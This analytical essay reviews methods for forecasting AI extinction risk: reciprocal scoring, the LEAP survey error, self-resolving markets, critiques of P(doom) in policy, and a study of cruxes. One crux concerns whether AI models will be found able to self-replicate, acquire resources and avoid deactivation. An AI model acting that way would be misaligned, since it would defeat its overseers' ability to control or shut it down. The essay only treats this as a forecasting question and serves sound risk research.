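In a second study in the same paper, two groups did try to match each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year and the next, and how much each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the total. Nobody can observe the same year with and without a mask mandate, so forecasts of a policy's effect can never be checked. The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. They ranked a three-week stay-at-home order first among single policies, although several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggested that many real orders were looser than the one in their question.

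The forecasts of total deaths did resolve, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and forecasters typically gave a 5% chance of more than 300,000. The count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Two teams can evidently agree on which policies work best and still badly underestimate the epidemic.

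Alexander added that he wouldn't be too impressed even if the forecasters' ranking matched the best published study. He had looked into the subject, decided which paper was best and relied on its results. The forecasters could have done the same, in which case agreement would mean that they had found the same paper he had.

Karger and colleagues also asked the forecasters, anonymously, whether they had been honest. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs and seven said they sometimes hadn't, with an average difference of about 15%. Seven of the 19 said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was objectively inaccurate, which would preserve any error the teams shared.

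### What the best predictors of other people believed

For dates after 2030, as Hadshar explains, participants in the XPT gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of superforecasters and experts. Their reciprocal scores depended on these predictions, so they could score well without moving their own forecasts towards the group's. But the scores also gave them no direct reward for taking care over their own forecasts.

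The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts (those with higher intersubjective accuracy) tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI. Among all superforecasters, the median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 0.088% among the top fifth on this measure. Among AI experts, the median was 3% overall and 0.24% for the top fifth. That top fifth contained only five experts, so the 0.24% is one person's forecast.

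These forecasters may have better judgment. To predict what others will say, a forecaster has to understand their arguments, which should also help with predicting events. Hadshar notes some evidence that people with better reciprocal scores are also more accurate on short-range questions, though it is unclear whether this holds for long-range ones. If it does, the lower estimates deserve more weight.

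The other interpretation is that the superforecasters did better because they knew the people they were predicting. They were about as good as the experts at predicting the experts, and their overall advantage came from predicting other members of their own small community, with whom they had often discussed forecasts. This familiarity could help them predict that a colleague would say 0.4%, but it is not evidence that 0.4% is right.

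Projection could also produce part of the pattern. If people assume that others think as they do, those with close to typical views will score well without special skill, and the most worried will score badly. That would explain why the most worried participants overestimated everyone else's worry, as Karger and colleagues reported in 2025. But projection can't be the whole explanation. The best-scoring superforecasters were well below their own group's median, so they would have guessed too low if they had assumed that everyone agreed with them.

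The most worried participants made extreme forecasts only at long range. Somebody who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous around 2050 would do the same, giving ordinary forecasts for the next few years and high ones for 2100. The pattern therefore doesn't have to mean that these participants were looking for confirmation of their views, although Karger and colleagues suggested that explanation.

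### Mistaking a forecast of opinions for a forecast of events

The Forecasting Research Institute itself confused a forecast of panellists' judgments with the probability of an outcome when it first reported results from LEAP. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say at the end of 2030 that each one best matched what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

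The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how much an expert's own probability for an outcome can differ from the share of the panel she should expect to choose it. In a simplified version of the example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 20% would choose it if it didn't. She should therefore expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the panel to choose "rapid". If an expert with the same opinion of the panel predicted that 23% would choose it, she would be giving rapid progress a chance of only about 4%.

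The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP used squared error, which rewards the average of 36%. Absolute error would have rewarded an answer of 20%, the share she considers most likely. Probably few respondents worked through this after reading three and a half pages of scenarios, and one, a superforecaster, said he had misread the question. Nobody knows how many others misread it, so correcting the report can't recover what the experts believed about rapid progress.

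The Forecasting Research Institute did correct the wording, and *Introducing LEAP* now gives 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Karger defended asking about the panel because anyone will be able to count its answers in 2030, while people may disagree about whether progress was rapid. He also pointed out that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the error in one of the 18 questions did not invalidate the rest, but recommended asking experts for their own probabilities and adding separate questions that the institute could score.

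### Markets that pay out on their own last forecast

Reciprocal scoring compares forecasters with people who know about as much as they do. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) instead compares them with someone better informed, the last participant to report. Participants give their probabilities one after another, and the market has some chance of closing after each report. When it closes, all but a few participants are paid according to how close they came to the final forecast. If the final forecast is q and a participant said p, her score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is highest when p equals q.

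This encourages honesty because a person who believes the probability is 30% should expect a better-informed person's forecast to average 30%. If she expected it to average 40%, she would already have reason to raise her own. The design also handles private information better, since later participants can learn from her report and use what she knows in the final forecast. But it doesn't remove shared errors. If the other forecasters all start from the same false assumption, the last one probably does too.

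*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of such methods, describes the design as closer to a series of predictions about peers than to a traditional market. An ordinary market that paid out on its own closing price would be a bubble, because the asset would have no value beyond what traders expected other traders to pay. The survey mentions a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. Its organisers settled it at the final prices when the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the replication outcomes correctly, but this is weak evidence about self-resolving markets, because the traders thought they were betting on real results.

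Alexander discussed a chain of prediction markets that ends in a real outcome. A market in 2095 would predict what happens in 2100, a market in 2090 would predict the price in the 2095 market, and so on back to the present. Traders would get paid every five years, and evidence that exposed a shared error would eventually move the price. This could work for AI timelines if the question were clear enough. For extinction, the final market fails because nobody would be left to collect on a correct bet that humanity would die out.

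## The case against using these probabilities in policy

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocked the habit of making up a number and calling it the "probability of doom". The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, had already argued a similar case in detail. They object to governments acting on these forecasts, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification. A company told to stop releasing open AI models, for example, could reasonably ask where the probability came from. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind academics or companies forecasting extinction.

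### Past cases, theory and judgment

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to past cases, to a theory or to her own judgment. Insurers use past cases, estimating a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers (a reference class). Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these provides much evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

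An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied that governments have to plan for many risks without a good reference class, such as the escalation of a war to nuclear weapons. That is true, but it doesn't tell forecasters which past cases to use. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people worried about AI started from the fact that the arrival of humans often wiped out less intelligent species, while the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly.

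Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, and then to guess how much that is. Narayanan and Kapoor consider both steps far less reliable than the asteroid model, and neither step helps estimate the risk of losing control of AI.

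The remaining basis for these probabilities is the forecasters' judgment. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts gave probabilities of extinction from AI between 0.25% and 12%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. The forecasters' written explanations contained much speculation and few quantitative models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record on other questions is not enough reason to trust such forecasts, since someone who is excellent at predicting elections would not persuade us that aliens will land within a year.

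They add that anyone who uses the XPT figures should prefer the superforecasters', because domain experts did worse than trained forecasters in past research. On the first XPT questions to resolve, however, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters did worse on AI.

### How scoring treats exaggerated risks

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability, and the second does too, except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the first gets the better score. It would take about a hundred million under the logarithmic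 score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

The numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only 1% of events, and by less than a percentage point on each. On average the honest forecaster's Brier score is better by about 0.0000003, and luck easily hides that.

However, the calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would be identical wherever they agreed, and most of the luck would cancel out. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, so an organiser who could identify such events would need only those questions. Bigger exaggerations are easier to detect. If somebody gives 1% to each of 299 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly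 none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance that none happened would be below 5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that this kind of exaggeration is undetectable in general. But nobody has 299 independent questions like whether AI will cause human extinction, and a forecaster who is careful about plane crashes might still exaggerate the danger of AI. Their argument about reference classes is stronger.

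Critics also think scoring rewards high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so they expect an unsure forecaster to choose the high end of her range. Suppose she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Her best report is the average, about 0.5%, which is half the high figure but about 5,000 times the low one. But 0.5% is also the right number for weighing expected costs and benefits, so the scoring rule doesn't mislead anyone who uses the forecast that way. For extinction, the incentive is to forecast too low, because nobody would be left to penalise a forecast of zero.

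### If nobody knows the risk, nobody knows that it is small

The first commenter on the essay asked whether the uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is negligible either. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to have shown this, but they call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, with no better reference class than the forecasts they reject.

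They also seem to have a rough number in mind. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her own 15% estimate techno-optimistic, they remarked that it was about a thousand times too high for that label, which would put the limit for an optimist at around 0.015%.

They argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, so they discuss why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why forecasters might underestimate it. This may be a good rule for deciding who has to persuade whom in a democracy, but it isn't evidence about how large the risk is.

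They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to respond faster to new evidence. They also see a place for forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build a relevant track record. The commenter accepted the advice about policies but wanted the policies to work well if the risk is high, too. That is harder, because some measures that would be worthwhile if the risk is high would be wasteful if it is low.

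### What numbers add to words

Governments that stop using probabilities will probably still use words such as "unlikely", which have their own problems. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as encouraging. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues) opens with this story and then measures how much accuracy forecasters lose when they give up numbers.

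They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made for Tetlock's team in the IARPA tournament. They rounded each one to the middle of a broad category, as if the forecaster had been able to choose only among a few phrases, and rescored it. These are the increases in Brier score on the median question:

| Group | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
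| All forecasters | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Seven equal categories match one set of guidelines for US intelligence analysts, and three match the habit of expressing "low", "moderate" or "high" confidence. Superforecasters lost the most from rounding because their original numbers were the most informative. Education and skill with numbers barely predicted who benefited from precision once the team allowed for overall accuracy, but people who had received an hour of training in probability benefited more.

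This is good evidence that subjective probabilities can be more than what Narayanan and Kapoor call feelings dressed up as numbers. But the questions closed an average of 76 days after the forecast, and none ran for several years. The categories are also much too wide to help with extinction. With seven categories, the lowest covers 0% to 14%, which includes both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Even the average superforecaster could reliably use only about 11 categories, each around nine percentage points wide.

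Across all forecasters, rounding forecasts in the lowest and highest categories made Brier scores 3.4% worse on average but 0.5% better at the median. Superforecasters did clearly worse after rounding in these categories too, so they could tell some very unlikely events from moderately unlikely ones. The study didn't test whether they could make finer distinctions, such as between 0.4% and 3%.

The Metaculus employee defended numbers on different grounds, saying that they let people compare views and hold each other to account. In the employee's example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first person also sees a 1% chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. Her figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one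 in 100,000, ten times her stated estimate. Had she used only words, nobody could have spotted the inconsistency. This kind of check doesn't require waiting until 2100, but a forecaster can pass it and still be badly wrong.

### Looking for disagreements that can be checked

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect beliefs about 2100 to events that people could check much sooner. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. It asked them to find cruxes, which are questions that resolve soon and whose answers would change someone's view of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

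*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12% over the eight weeks, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap doesn't reflect opinion in general. But the gap's persistence is informative, because the study addressed some of the complaints about the XPT. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31, and the paper reports that each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

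Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers collected forecasts on the most promising. The best one for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". For the pair of participants in the middle of the results, it works like this:

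| | Sceptic | Worried participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of existential catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The sceptic gave "yes" a 15% chance and the worried participant 31.5%. With a combined figure of 22%, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5%. Nearly all the chance of closer agreement comes from a "no", which would reassure the worried participant, because a "yes" would widen the gap between these two.

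This is partly because a person's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. The organisers also suggest that 2030 may be too early to learn much about 2100, or that they missed better questions.

For each group, the most informative question that would be settled before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether superforecasters would raise their estimates, and the worried group's was whether well-known AI safety researchers would halve theirs. If those people share an error, waiting for them to change their minds won't reveal it.

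Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) note in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that many forecasts of explosive progress assume AI will automate AI research. They plan to repeatedly test this assumption, which could serve as a crux, using long, open-ended research tasks. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents wrote. The three researchers expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and want society's resilience to become a central defence against AI risks. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier preference for policies that don't depend on one estimate.

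The 2023 study included a similar question, about whether AI would create and deploy new AI software on its own by 2030. A "yes" would leave the sceptics' median at 0.21% and the worried group's at 30%, and a "no" would leave them at 0.10% and about 21%. On these figures, better measurements of automated research would do little to settle the argument about extinction.

### When the disagreement changes a decision

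Some of the sceptics thought the gap mattered less than it seemed. One said that a 1% risk was already high, and another said that the policy response should be the same for a 1% chance of most of humanity dying as for a 25% chance. Whether the same response is right in both cases depends on what people would have to give up for it.

Suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth, and would cost 0.1% of everything at stake. If the risk is p, the measure removes 0.1 × p of it, so the expected benefit exceeds the cost when

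0.1 × p > 0.1%, or p > 1%

The XPT medians fall on either side of that threshold. At the AI experts' 3%, the benefit is 0.3% of what is at stake, three times the cost, but at the superforecasters' 0.38% it is only 0.038%, well below the cost. A government considering this measure has to decide whose estimate to use.

If the measure costs only 0.01%, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and both medians are high enough to support the measure. Anyone who rejects it on these terms is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, even without stating a number. However, the superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts had a median of 0.088%, just under the threshold.

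All of this assumes that the government should maximise expected value and that somebody knows the measure would cut the risk by a tenth. The XPT medians provide no such estimate. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that policymakers need to know what a measure would change, and that it is unclear how a probability of doom deals with cause and effect. It is also hard to say what "no mitigation" would mean for AI, because companies make their products more controllable for commercial reasons. At a cost of 0.01%, the measure is still justified on the superforecasters' median if it removes at least 2.6% of the risk, so the assumed tenth could be somewhat too high without changing the result.

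The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) argues in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The calculation uses only the size of the reduction, but how plausible that reduction is still depends on the disputed probability of extinction. A drop of 0.1 percentage points would remove a thirtieth of the risk if the AI experts' 3% is right, and more than a quarter if the superforecasters' 0.38% is right.

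Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper worry is that counting everyone who might ever live as being at stake would let almost any forecast above zero justify almost any expense. A measure's fixed cost in money becomes a tiny share of what is at stake, so the probability needed to justify the measure falls towards zero. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a very small chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite.
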